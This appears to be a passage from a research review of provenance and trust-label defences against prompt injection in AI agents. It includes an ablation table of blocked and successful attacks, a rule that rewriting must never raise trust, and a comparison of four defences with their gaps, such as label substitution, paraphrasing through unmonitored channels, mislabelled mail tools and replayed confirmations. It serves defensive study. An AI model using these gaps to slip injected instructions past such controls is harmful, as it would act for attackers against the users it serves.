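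| Version | Ordinary attack | Agent presents a valid label from unrelated trusted data | Agent forges a label for a system without the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| No ledger | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| No untrusted labels | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No check before the action | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

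The signature prevents an agent from changing a label, but the agent can still present a label that belongs to other content. The ledger reveals this substitution because it still records the untrusted text.

The utility test had three legitimate tasks, far too few to estimate how much the layer would disrupt work in a company. The layer blocked one, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. All three succeeded once an authorised person or policy could endorse that number, with a record of the decision. Because untrusted text restricts the whole context, an agent that often reads scanned documents would need many such endorsements.

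### Trust must not rise when text is rewritten

Each of these failures leads to the same two requirements. If the origin is part of text that a model writes, the model can drop it and an attacker can try to forge it. The security layer therefore has to store the origin somewhere the model can't write. And if rewriting could raise trust, an attacker would only have to wait for the next note, summary or relay. So for any new text *y* based on *x₁* to *xₙ*:

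trust(*y*) ≤ min(trust(*x₁*), …, trust(*xₙ*))

Trust can rise only through a recorded endorsement. This is label propagation extended to later runs and other agents.

| Remedy | Is the origin outside model-written text? | Can rewriting raise trust? |
|---|---|---|
| PPMF | Yes, in fields that the platform fills in | No, if those fields are correct |
| Predicted labels for notes | Partly: the label is separate, but a model chooses the source behind it | Yes, if the model chooses the wrong source |
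| Gate for the user's messages | Yes, in signed copies of the messages | No: a summary can't add to the policy's input |
| MCP layer | Yes, in the ledger | No, for text that stays within the layer's view |

PPMF meets both requirements under its own assumptions, but it checks only the notes behind a call's arguments, not everything that led the agent to make the call. The tests also used confirmations without time or amount limits. A stranger's note might therefore prompt the agent to repeat a payment that Alice once confirmed. Limits on each approval, like those in AGATE, would help.

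The predicted labels are inadequate, even though no unauthorised action occurred in that test, because an attacker could try to word a claim so that the model attributes it to Alice. A safer version would have the software record which messages went into each note and give the note the trust level of the least trusted message. Zhan and colleagues included such a rule among their comparisons, but it lets one outside message lower the trust of every note from the same conversation.

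The gate for user messages is the strictest of the four because it gives rewritten text no authority. This works for a request, which the software can copy exactly, but it wouldn't work for memory, which is meant to be shorter than the original.

The MCP layer has two gaps. The first is that untrusted text loses its label if an agent restates it in its own words and sends it through a channel that the layer doesn't handle. Yocam and colleagues suggest marking everything an agent writes as untrusted once its context is untrusted. The second gap is in the starting labels. The layer treats a tool's output as trusted unless the tool is on the list of decoders or used untrusted input. If nobody added Alice's mail-reading tool to that list, a stranger's plain email would start out as trusted, and every later step would keep the wrong label.

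Text from an outside email could go through all three kinds of rewriting, first in one agent's report, then in a conversation summary, and then in a saved note. None of these studies traced text through all three. In their survey of 71 works on tracing agents, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain, and few reports of records protected against tampering.
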